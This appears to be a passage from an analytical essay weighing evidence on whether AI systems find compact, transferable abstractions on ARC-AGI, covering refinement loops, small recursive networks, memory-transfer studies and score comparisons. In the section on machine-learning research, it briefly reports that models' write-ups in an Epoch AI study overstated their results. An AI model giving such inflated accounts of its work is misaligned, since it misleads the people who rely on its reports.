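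The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues sorted the puzzles into five groups by how many people solved them. Their models beat the human average on the hardest group and fell below it on the easiest. If the models had found the puzzles' rules the way people do, both would probably struggle with the same puzzles. Li and colleagues suggest that some rules are simple to write as code but hard for people to see, while people have prior knowledge that the synthetic puzzles did not convey.

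### The colour code

When contestants publish their synthetic puzzles, outsiders can at least see how many there are. Companies seldom disclose what their models were trained on, so outsiders have to look for indirect evidence. ARC Prize (2025) found some while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Chollet and colleagues discussed it again in their January 2026 report. The test software gave the model the grids as digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to them.

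A random assignment of ten colours to ten digits would get both colours right only once in 90 times. The model was almost certainly trained on ARC's colour code and recognized the format from the arrangement of the numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model. They don't know whether Google included it deliberately or how much it raised the score.

A model can know the colour code without knowing the answers, because it could have picked the code up from public puzzles, from software that displays them or from discussions of ARC, none of which contain the hidden grids. Chollet and colleagues worry about a subtler kind of overfitting, which keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, a model with a lot of practice on public puzzles and their variants could do well on the hidden set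 without having seen any of it.

Results from an open model suggest that a model can be exposed to the puzzle format without recalling the answers, even when those answers are public. Nguyen and Trinh gave Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model, two long attempts at each of the 172 test inputs in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. It solved 84, and in about half of its attempts it reached the 64,000-token limit before it had finished reasoning. A model that had memorized the answers would not have needed to reason at such length and should have solved far more than half of the inputs.

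## Refinement loops

Vahdati and colleagues' third premise is that the strongest ARC systems depend on refinement loops. Chollet and colleagues called these loops the defining theme of 2025 and use the term for revising either a program or the model itself. ARC puzzles suit this method because the demonstration outputs supply the feedback.

On the invented puzzle, a loop might start with a program that paints blue objects red. The program reproduces the first demonstration output. In the second pair, it paints the two blue squares red and leaves the yellow L-shape yellow, so 15 cells are wrong. In the third, it paints the single blue cell red and leaves the green bar green, so another 11 are wrong. The system shows a language model the program and the wrong cells and asks for a repair. The objects that should have turned red were yellow and green, so colour can't be the criterion. Both were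 the largest objects in their grids. The next program paints the largest object red and gets all 300 cells right, so the loop stops.

The loop would also have stopped at "paint the widest object red", or at a rule that is hardly general, such as "paint twelve-cell blue rectangles, yellow L-shapes and ten-cell green bars red". That rule fits all three pairs and changes nothing in the test input. In terms of the two-part code, this kind of feedback measures the corrections but not the length of the rule. A loop will favour compact rules only if the model tends to propose them or the designers add a preference for them.

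Loops differ in what they revise:

- **Programs.** The system runs the code on the demonstration inputs and compares the grids, as above.
- **Sentences.** The rule is an instruction in English, so a model has to carry it out on each demonstration input before the system can compare anything.
- **Weights.** In test-time training, the mismatch is a number, the loss on the demonstration outputs, and the repair is a small change to the network's weights.
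- **Internal state.** The weights stay fixed while the network feeds its draft answer back into itself and revises it. When it works on a test input, it has no correct grid to compare with, so it relies on what it learned in training about improving drafts.

### Evolving instructions in English

Jeremy Berman, an AI researcher, has built loops of the first two kinds. His 2024 system had Claude Sonnet 3.5 write and revise Python programs. According to ARC Prize, the model scored 14% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by itself and 53.6% inside the loop. For ARC-AGI-2 he replaced Python with English, because, as Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, many of the harder rules would have required unwieldy, brittle code. The newer system works as follows:

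1. The model Grok-4 writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle.
2. Other copies of Grok-4 follow each instruction on the demonstration inputs. The instruction's score depends on how many outputs come out right, with partial credit for correct cells.
3. If no instruction is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the five best separately, using a marked-up comparison of the wrong and right grids.
4. If there is still no perfect instruction, Grok-4 sees the five best together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

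With at most 40 instructions per puzzle, this system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

An instruction in English can be short and easy to inspect, but how well it works depends on the model that interprets it. "Paint the largest object red" works because Grok-4 already has the concept of an object, and two copies of the model may still carry out the same sentence differently. Trelis notes in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that this approach was not possible with weaker models, so the loop evidently needed a model that already had most of the concepts.

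Berman, whose own loop had just set a record, doubts that such models reason in a general way. He reports more than 100,000 records of models producing obviously false instructions. In some cases a model keeps calling an object symmetrical when it plainly isn't, even after a correction. He thinks models learn the logic of mathematics and the logic of programming as separate skills that transfer only partly. Vahdati and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

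### Poetiq's harness

Poetiq's harness runs a company's finished model in a loop. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, the harness also monitors its own progress and decides when to stop. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54% and the price per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. That is a gain of about 14.5 points for each tenfold increase in price, almost exactly the slope in the first premise, although Vahdati and colleagues estimated that slope on ARC-AGI-1.

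This result partly supports the scaling account, since the model's knowledge stayed the same and only the spending rose, but how the money was spent also mattered. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which relied on long reasoning, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, and the harness scored nine points higher for less than half that price.

Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. The Decoder reported that Poetiq's harness reached 75% with GPT-5.2, though not in an official semi-private test. The method therefore works with more than one model, but it may be limited to one kind of problem. Chollet and colleagues describe the harnesses they had seen as domain-specific and add that the underlying model must already know the domain well.

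ARC Prize expected companies to build refinement loops into their own services. Deep Think later scored 84.6% at less than half the price of Poetiq's 54% result. The improvement may reflect such loops, better training or both.

### Learning from failed attempts

A refinement loop can be little more than a large number of guesses. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt described a 2024 method that sampled about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, with some revision, and chose among them by how well they reproduced the demonstrations. Testing whether revision does more than guessing requires giving both the same number of attempts.

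Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, made that comparison. They also built SOAR, a system that trains a language model on its own search attempts. Their scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles include these:

| Base model | 1 program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs, 3,000 repairs | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
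| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 1.00% | 12.63% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
| Mistral-Large-2, 123 billion | 2.50% | 19.75% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

Replacing half the guesses with repairs more than doubled the smallest model's score (third and fourth columns). If the loop helped only by adding guesses, the two columns would be about equal. The feedback evidently gave the model usable information about what was wrong. The model still had limits, however, and its score stopped rising after about 5,200 attempts.

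SOAR raises that limit by learning from failures. Suppose the model proposes "paint blue objects red" for the invented puzzle. The program is wrong for that puzzle but right for another in which blue objects turn red. SOAR runs the program on the demonstration inputs, records the results as the correct outputs of a new puzzle, and trains the model on that puzzle and program. This method, called hindsight relabelling, turns every program that runs successfully into a correct training example. SOAR also trains the model on successful repairs. It favours shorter programs when assembling its final training set, which adds some of the pressure towards compactness that ordinary loops lack.

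The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.25% to 36.25% in stages. Training on its own attempts brought it to 19.9%. Training on attempts pooled from all five models in the experiment, most of them larger, brought it to 33.0%, so much of what it learned came from programs that larger models had found. The rest of the gain came from two further rounds on the test puzzles, in which SOAR used only the demonstration pairs. A vote across all five models reached 52%.

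The first two of these steps used only the 400 training puzzles, yet they improved the search on 400 other puzzles. The telling measure for the woman with the colour key was whether her solving time fell over many puzzles, and SOAR improved in a similar way by finding more solutions with the same number of attempts. But 6,000 attempts per puzzle in every round is still a very long search by human standards.

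### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) repeatedly revises its internal state. Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published it in June 2025 and reported 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only 27 million parameters. In its brain-inspired design, a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module update a shared internal state, and an outer loop runs both again, up to 16 times. Each pass produces a draft grid and a score that indicates whether to continue.

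The ARC Prize team first checked the result on semi-private puzzles, where HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then removed or changed one part at a time, a procedure called ablation. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the effects on the public puzzles:

| Part | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces both modules | Score stays within about 5 points |
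| Outer loop | Two passes in place of one | Gain of 13 points |
| Outer loop | Eight passes in place of one | Score doubles |
| Augmentation | 300 altered copies of each puzzle, not 1,000 | Almost no loss |
| Augmentation | 30 altered copies | Score within 4% of the best |
| Training puzzles | Only the test puzzles' own demonstration pairs | Score falls from 41% to 31% |

The hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little, but the outer loop contributed a great deal, mostly during training. Training the network to refine its answers apparently improved its first answer too. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with a single pass. Allowing it more passes when answering had a smaller effect.

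HRM, in the last row, trained on demonstration pairs from 960 puzzles: 400 from the ARC training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 on which Sapient then tested it. It never saw the answers to the test inputs. Leaving out the 560 puzzles from the first two sources lowered its score by only ten points, and ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks". "Memorizing" is misleading, since the network still had to apply what it had stored to a new input. ARC Prize describes HRM more accurately when it says that HRM does test-time training without pretraining, much as CompressARC does, and encodes a program for each puzzle in its weights.

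The 31% score also doesn't show that training on one puzzle does little to help with others, because the network still trained on 400 puzzles together. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle separately would give about 21%, but had no time to run the experiment. Vakde later trained a different network and got 44% with the puzzles together and 20% with them separate, which makes the guess plausible. If the guess is right, about half of HRM's score comes from learning from other puzzles.

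### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept the loop and dropped the hierarchy. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. That count excludes the puzzle embeddings, an omission Vakde objected to. The network works with the input grid x, a draft answer y, and working notes z that don't correspond to any grid.

1. The network updates z six times, each time using x, y and the current z.
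2. It updates y once, using y and the new z.
3. It carries out these two steps three times in all. During training, only the third round affects the weights directly.
4. In training, a program compares the draft with the correct output and adjusts the weights. The network then starts again from its latest y and z, up to 16 times. On a test input it does all 16 without any comparison.

The same two layers therefore run up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times for one answer. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. A 27-million-parameter network that answered in one pass scored 21.0% and 0.0%.

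HRM and TRM answer using the test input and an identifier for the puzzle, without the demonstration pairs. Each altered copy of a puzzle has its own identifier. Each identifier stands for a list of 512 numbers that the network learned while training on the demonstrations. If the rule is to paint the largest object red, those numbers have to convey it.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the trained version of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify TRM's results. With the right identifiers, it solved 40% of the public puzzles when it voted over 1,000 altered copies, and 29.25% without the vote. With blank or random identifiers, it solved none. They also checked the draft after each step of the loop. With voting, the first draft was already right on 38.25% of the puzzles, and the fourth was right on 40.5%. Running the loop longer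 than in training didn't help.

The network gets information about the rule only through the identifier, so the fall to zero need not mean that it had stored answers. A person who saw the test input without any demonstrations would fail too. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each identifier works as a key to a stored program, which the shared network then carries out. They call this a hypothesis because they studied only the network's behaviour.

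The design does count against compactness and transfer in other ways. The network can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's demonstrations. At 16 bits per number, each identifier can store 8,192 bits, while the rule about the largest object took 30 and a plain list of the three outputs took 997. The identifiers may hold much less than that, but we can't tell from TRM's score alone. The vote over altered copies adds almost 11 points, which is mild evidence against abstraction, as it was for MindsAI's network.

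### Inside the loop

Two studies of HRM's internal workings describe its loop in nearly opposite terms, though both worked mainly on puzzles other than ARC. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) followed its drafts on very hard Sudokus. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from pass to pass. On a single puzzle, it usually stayed level for many passes and then dropped to zero almost at once, or the network settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. HRM sometimes failed Sudokus with only one empty cell. Ren and Liu call this guessing, and they raised HRM's score from 55.0% to 96.9% by adding easier practice puzzles and giving the network more varied guesses.

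*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same loop as iterative refinement of a solution. Its evidence is mostly averages, which would look smooth even if each puzzle had a sudden jump at a different point, so the two descriptions may be compatible.

Rodrigues and Kang also searched for a small set of internal features that the network mostly relies on. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Switching off the 50 top-ranked features did no more damage than switching off 50 random ones. This is the kind of internal evidence Krakauer and colleagues had asked for, and here it counts against a compact representation. It is weaker evidence about ARC, because the tests that intervened in the recurrent state used Sudoku and mazes, where the rules never change. Rodrigues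 and Kang acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may also be poorly suited to such networks.

On ARC, *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that the internal states of HRM and TRM change most in the early steps, but without the single sharp drop seen in mazes. This is consistent with TRM's good first drafts.

### Search or discovery

Vahdati and colleagues treat a loop as search that makes up for a missing abstraction, since a solver with the right idea would not need thousands of attempts. ARC Prize takes nearly the opposite view in its December 2025 review, writing that, in terms of information theory, "refinement is intelligence". People also propose a rule, notice that an example contradicts it and try another. If people find abstractions this way, the use of a loop is little evidence about whether a system has found one, and we should look at the rule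 it ends with.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran the most directly relevant ablation. They tested the open model DeepSeek V3.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The model solved 15.5% of them when it answered directly in a single attempt. Their first harness, in which some agents explored the demonstrations and took notes and others turned the notes into Python, scored 57.5%. Removing the repair of faulty programs lowered that score by only 0.75 points, which could be chance. In a second harness, an agent whose program kept failing could abandon its idea and send out new explorers with a list of approaches that had failed. This raised the score to 67.25%.

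Usually either most of the candidate programs for a puzzle were right or none were. The systems were already good at choosing among candidates, but on the remaining puzzles they lacked the right idea. Pourcel and colleagues found repair far more valuable than Moghe and Chin did, but they mostly used weaker models and allowed 3,000 repairs per puzzle. Moghe and Chin allowed one repair per program, and only if the program already passed at least half of the demonstrations.

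A defender of the search view can correctly say that the model lacked the abstraction and the second harness kept searching. But the explorers received evidence about which kinds of rule had failed, and they then proposed different kinds. This is much closer to how the woman arrived at counting holes than to drawing 8,000 programs and keeping the ones that fit.

One of their puzzles also shows that a loop's feedback can miss a wrong rule. The solver has to draw a border around nested shapes and work out how thick it should be. The intended rule depends on the size of the innermost shape. All five programs from the first harness instead used the larger of the gap between the shapes and the difference between their colour codes, with a special case for single cells. This rule fits all five demonstrations, so the loop had no error to repair, but it makes the border one cell too thick in the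 test. In the second harness, four of five agents made the same mistake. The fifth treated its formula as doubtful, launched explorers to consider shape, and found the intended rule.

A person would hardly think of subtracting one colour from another, and the special case is the sort of patch that a loop accepts when it doesn't penalize length. Yet we can identify the fault only because the loop produced a readable program. HRM and TRM search much less at answer time, since their first drafts are nearly as good as their last. They searched during training, by adjusting their weights, and nobody has managed to read the resulting rules. ARC Prize expects such implicit programs not to generalize. Judged by the form of the final rule, the systems that search most openly have the better claim to abstraction, the opposite of what we would expect from the third premise.

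## Transfer to new puzzles and to other fields

An abstraction should help with more than one puzzle, and a rule can be short and readable without doing so. The fourth premise of Vahdati and colleagues is that current systems fail this test. They call the comparison between ARC-AGI versions the "critical diagnostic". Because every kind of system scores lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, they infer that what the systems learned does not carry over to puzzles that combine more steps.

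### How far scores fell

Vahdati and colleagues describe a consistent fall in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 across all types of system. They put it at a factor of two to three in their abstract and 2.5 to 3 (a loss of 60% to 67%) in most of the survey. Berman's system, which evolves instructions in English, fits the narrower range, with a fall from 79.6% to 29.4%, a factor of 2.7.

Most of the survey's other examples don't fit. GPT-5.2 Pro fell from 90.5% to 54.2% (a factor of 1.7), Claude Opus 4.6 from 93.0% to 68.8% (1.4), Gemini 3 Deep Think from 96.0% to 84.6% (1.1) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from 40.3% to 5% (8). One of the survey's charts shows seven systems losing between 23% and 77% of their scores, or factors of 1.3 to 4.3. The 77% matches the drop from MindsAI's 55.5% in the 2024 contest to its 12.64% in 2025, so it seems to compare entries from two different years.

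In general, systems that scored higher on the first version lost a smaller share of their score on the second. Vahdati and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the fall "scale-dependent". They add that frontier models narrow the gap only through "orders-of-magnitude cost increases". But Opus 4.6 cost $1.88 per puzzle on the first version and $3.64 on the second, and Deep Think's price also roughly doubled. The cost claim makes more sense as a comparison with the 2025 Kaggle winner, but the 2026 winner passed 90% under the contest's limits.

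By November 2026 the gap had almost closed for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% and 95.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%. Weaker models' scores still drop steeply. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 74.0% and 23.5%. A limit common to all current designs would not produce this spread.

### Harder puzzles

People also do worse on the second version, with the average individual score falling from 76% on ARC-AGI-1 to 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the survey. Any solver who sometimes makes mistakes will score lower on a harder test, so we need a rough estimate of how far scores would fall from difficulty alone.

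The survey's own figures allow a rough estimate. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average puzzle takes 1.3 steps in the first version and 2.7 in the second. Suppose a solver has the same chance of getting each step right, and a mistake in any step ruins the answer. Then

expected ARC-AGI-2 score = (ARC-AGI-1 score)^(2.7 ÷ 1.3).

For the average person this gives 0.76^2.08, or about 57%.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Expected from the extra steps |
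|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 76% | 60% | 57% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 54% |
| Berman's system | 79.6% | 29.4% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 97% |

Scores for people and GPT-6.2 fell about as much as expected from the extra steps alone. The other systems' scores fell between 7 and 33 points more than expected. The estimate is crude, since steps are not equally hard and the two human averages come from different groups of people. It still gives the fourth premise some support, because the length of the puzzles doesn't fully explain the drop for most systems of 2025 and for weaker ones released since.

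Vahdati and colleagues conclude that AI systems have trouble combining operations, because they consider the number of operations the "only systematic difference" between the versions. But elsewhere in the survey they list other differences, such as symbols to interpret and wrong rules that look plausible.

Chollet and colleagues say they gave ARC-AGI-2 greater generalization difficulty, so the simplest rule that fits the demonstrations is more often wrong. A solver that always accepts the first rule that fits, such as "paint the widest object red", will get more of these puzzles wrong, even if it understands objects and area.

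The designers' choice of puzzles also widens the gap between people and machines. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and they tried to make the puzzles resist brute-force search. Selecting puzzles this way will lower programs' scores further, regardless of which abilities the programs lack.

Finally, transfer is an improvement due to earlier learning, so a fall in score can't measure it. Suppose a system scores 90% on the first version and 50% on the second, and we also test an otherwise identical copy that never practised on the first version. If the copy scores 20% on the second version, practice raised the original system's score by 30 points, but if the copy also scores 50%, practice made no difference. The original system's published scores would be the same in both cases.

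### Pang's library

Pang's library of programs appears to offer evidence of transfer between puzzles. Model calls per puzzle fell from 36 to 10, which Vahdati and colleagues attribute to "cross-task knowledge transfer".

The library starts empty. For each new puzzle, the system runs every stored program on the demonstration inputs and scores each one by how many outputs and cells it gets right. It then shows the language model two of the more successful programs and asks for a better one. The best new program joins the library. Pang first filled the library by running the system once over the public training puzzles.

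On the harder red-object puzzle, in which a key assigns a colour to each number of holes, a stored program for "paint the largest object red" would get most cells right. The prompt would include this program, so the model would only have to change the rule for choosing the colour. A system that starts from scratch would also have to work out that it should paint the largest object.

However, the drop from 36 to 10 seems to reflect the different designs of two systems rather than what the library saved. Berman reports that his system, which keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next, uses 36 prompts per puzzle: 30 for the first instructions, five for separate revisions and one for a joint revision. The survey's 36 is very probably this number. Pang chose the ten calls, as two rounds of five programs each. The comparison is also uneven, because Berman's 36 prompts cover only the writing of the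 instructions, and his system needs further calls to carry them out on the demonstrations.

There is some indirect evidence that the library helps. Both systems used Grok-4 and scored about the same on ARC-AGI-1, but Pang's cost $3.97 per puzzle, less than half as much as Berman's. Reusing programs may explain part of the saving, but so may writing rules in Python, because a computer can test them without calling the model again. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Pang's system again with the library emptied before every puzzle.

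### Measuring what a system keeps

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a test built around that comparison. It uses programs that generate any number of new grids for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, so the same rule can appear many times with different answers. A system works through 200 rounds covering 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, often with long gaps in between.

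In each round, the system receives a label for the rule and a test input. It can request a demonstration pair or submit an answer. Each pair and each wrong answer adds one penalty point, up to eight pairs and eight wrong answers. If the system never finds the answer, it gets the full 16 points.

On the red-object puzzle, a system might request three pairs, submit the grid for "widest", learn that it is wrong and then submit the grid for "largest". This would use four points in total. If the system remembers the rule, it will use no points on its next visit.

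After the 200 rounds, Lenton and colleagues stop all learning and give the system two tests of 100 puzzles each. The test of memory has four new grids for each of the 25 rules. The test of generalization has 100 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, whose rules the system did not meet in the 200 rounds. They then repeat both tests with the system's memory wiped before every puzzle and compute

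share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory kept) ÷ cost with memory wiped.

If a system uses eight points per puzzle without its memory and two with it, the share saved is 0.75. A share of zero means the memory saved nothing, and a negative share means the system used more points with the memory than without it. The public evaluation puzzles may have been in a model's original training data, but that would help the model equally with and without the memory.

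Most of the experiments used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The table gives the share saved on each test.

| What the system keeps | Qwen, old rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, old rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pairs it has bought | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Notes of its own choosing | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
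| Changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | | |

Stored programs were the best form of memory for recurring rules. They beat stored demonstrations because the system didn't have to work out the rule again. On new rules, Lenton and colleagues found no savings from stored programs that they could distinguish from chance.

With its notes in ordinary language, GLM saved a small but measurable share on new rules (0.08, from three separate runs). Qwen did not get this benefit, even from GLM's notes. Lenton and colleagues put everything GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens of programs, grids and notes, into Qwen's instructions. Qwen then saved 0.64 on the old rules and 0.02 on the new ones.

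### Training the weights

The last row of the table is the exception. Lenton and colleagues let Qwen play the 200 rounds and asked GLM what it would have done at each point Qwen reached. They then trained added weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. What Qwen learned from 25 rules cut its costs on 100 other puzzles by 29%, which is transfer by any ordinary standard.

Part of what Qwen learned in training was how to use its harness, which has little to do with solving puzzles. Before training, it often failed to write a reply that the harness could read, and it solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles there, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up without tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52. Learning to use the harness could explain all of the rise from 18 to 31 but not the rest, so Qwen must also have become better at finding rules or at checking them.

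Qwen learned these abilities by imitating GLM, which was the better solver from the start and had also read instructions from Lenton and colleagues on how to play. Qwen never saw those instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Qwen for its own successes and a form of self-distillation, neither of which relied on imitating GLM's full replies, but Qwen did not learn reliably either way. The experiment shows that a network can learn transferable skills from another model's example. The failed attempts are weak evidence that a model of this size could not find such skills alone.

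The share saved on new puzzles rose to 0.40 when the number of rules went from 25 to 50, then levelled off, at 0.39 with 100 rules. The training data grew along with the number of rules, so either could explain the rise. Li and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off when they added hand-written seed programs.

### Why stored programs did not carry over

Pang's library seemed to help with new puzzles, while the programs in Continual-ARC did not. These results conflict much less if the drop from 36 calls to 10 did not measure transfer. The two libraries also work differently. Continual-ARC stores each program under its rule's label and runs it only when that rule returns, so a program for "paint the largest object red" is never tried on the colour key. Pang's system tries every stored program on every puzzle and lets the model adapt the closest ones.

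The two studies also measure efficiency differently. Pang was trying to reduce calls to a language model. Lenton and colleagues penalize demonstrations and wrong answers, and they record computation without scoring it. A library that halved the model's work on each puzzle but left it needing the same demonstrations would do very well by Pang's measure and show no benefit by theirs. When GLM followed a set procedure for writing and testing programs, with nothing kept between puzzles, its penalty averaged 2.60 points per new puzzle. Demonstrations accounted for 1.86 of those points, which left little that a library of programs could reduce.

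It may also be better to store small functions than whole programs. One set of 160 functions, which do things like fill cells or shift an object, can express all 400 training rules in ARC-AGI-1, and much of the set applies to the evaluation puzzles too. A system that stored such functions should be able to reuse some of them for a new rule.

Lenton and colleagues tested this idea in two ways. First, they instructed GLM to build up a file of small, general functions and to write each solution as a short combination of them. The final file had 75 functions, but 21 of GLM's 25 programs simply called one function that contained the entire solution. Only one function, which found the background colour, was used in two different programs. The share saved on new puzzles was −0.04, which is no different from zero.

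They then gave GLM a ready-made library of the 131 functions that the 25 rules and their parts use. It saved nothing on new puzzles (−0.06) or on the old rules (−0.04), although people had built those rules from these functions. GLM used the library in fewer than one puzzle in ten and wrote ordinary Python for the rest.

GLM may have had little need for the library, since a model that can write "find the largest object" in a few lines of Python gains almost nothing from a function that does the same. If so, the concepts were already in its weights, and the library only duplicated them. Still, the result seems to count against the abstraction account, because a solver that relies on reusable parts should use them when they are available. The experiment can't distinguish a model that has the concepts from one that doesn't recognize when they are useful, though GLM solved most of the puzzles,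 which favours the first explanation.

Other systems have made better use of stored parts. Lenton and colleagues cite DreamCoder, which rewrites its solutions to extract the parts they share, and report that these parts let it solve progressively harder ARC puzzles. They also cite ArcMemo, which stores concepts from earlier solutions and raised a language model's score above its score without a memory. Systems can therefore reuse stored parts on ARC, but giving a model a library doesn't guarantee that it will reuse what it stores.

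Apart from these cases, the clearest transfer on ARC has come from training weights on many puzzles, as with Vakde's network and SOAR. The results of Lenton and colleagues fit this pattern. This is a problem for anyone looking for abstractions that are both compact and transferable, because nobody has shown that what the trained weights contain is compact. The stored programs are compact and readable, but each helps mainly with its own puzzle.

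Weights and programs may work together, as they perhaps do in Frieder's system, with the weights supplying general concepts and a program encoding the rule of one puzzle. In that case, any transfer would come from the weights, and a 30-bit rule would be found in the program.

### Mathematics

Krakauer and colleagues expect a good abstraction to be useful in other fields, as the inverse square law was. If AI systems had acquired such general abilities, we might expect effects well outside ARC.

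The strongest evidence that AI systems have found compact, transferable abstractions comes from mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October together with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless a very large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

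A system that only retrieved stored solutions could not have produced the proof. The proof also casts doubt on the survey's stronger claim, from February 2026, that no current system discovers abstractions spontaneously. However, Moshkovitz's remark is about novelty, and a construction can be new without being compact or useful elsewhere. If mathematicians can explain this one briefly and apply it to other problems, it will be a good counterexample to the survey's claim.

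OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. The low score was partly due to how the harness handled the model's memory. If the model had one general ability to find rules, its results should have been more even, unless the harness was the main obstacle.

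OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. One underlying improvement could have raised both scores, but so could separate training on mathematics and on games.

### Machine-learning research

The results from machine-learning research are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Neither had seen the human method. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

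GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, but its ability to find something new in mathematics evidently did not fully carry over to a field that its developers know well and that has plenty of training text. Two newer models in Epoch AI's study already had information about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so the lack of that one idea can't have been the only obstacle.

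Agents have had similar trouble with longer projects. Research & Development World describes agents that had six days and a budget of $3,000 each. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject".

One explanation for the contrast is that AI systems can check their work more easily in some fields than in others. A proof checker can confirm each step of a proof, and a program can test a proposed ARC rule against the demonstration outputs in a fraction of a second. Testing a new training method requires slow, expensive experiments, whose results may be hard to interpret. Vahdati and colleagues similarly say that AI reasoning depends on how well the training data cover a field and on whether the task provides verifiable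 feedback.

That explanation is closer to the scaling account, because it attributes success to practice and checking. But it doesn't exclude abstraction, because even when feedback shows that a proposed rule or proof is wrong, the system still has to propose a right one. The Unique Games proof is hard to attribute to coverage if its central construction wasn't in any training data.

These cases are weak evidence about what caused the ARC gains. The small networks and Kaggle entries behind many of those gains played no part in the mathematical results, and a frontier model's proof doesn't show how the same model solves a coloured grid. A system that fails to invent a training method may still find a rule such as "paint the largest object red", because ARC puzzles are designed to have fairly short solutions and research problems may not have them.

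## Whether correct answers come from the intended rule

An ARC score counts correct grids, however the solver reached them. A system can therefore earn points with a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the demonstrations by using a feature the puzzle's author did not intend. In the invented puzzle, the shortcut "paint the widest object red" fails on the test input, but other shortcuts give the correct answer. For example, a solver could draw the smallest possible box around each object and paint the object with the biggest box red. This rule fits all three demonstrations. It selects the blue rectangle in the first pair, where the boxes cover 12, 4 and 3 cells, the L-shape in the second, where its box covers 16 cells and each blue square's covers 4, and the green bar in the third, where its box is the biggest at 10 cells. On the test input, the grey square's box covers 9 cells and the blue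 line's covers 6, so the solver paints the grey square and gets the point.

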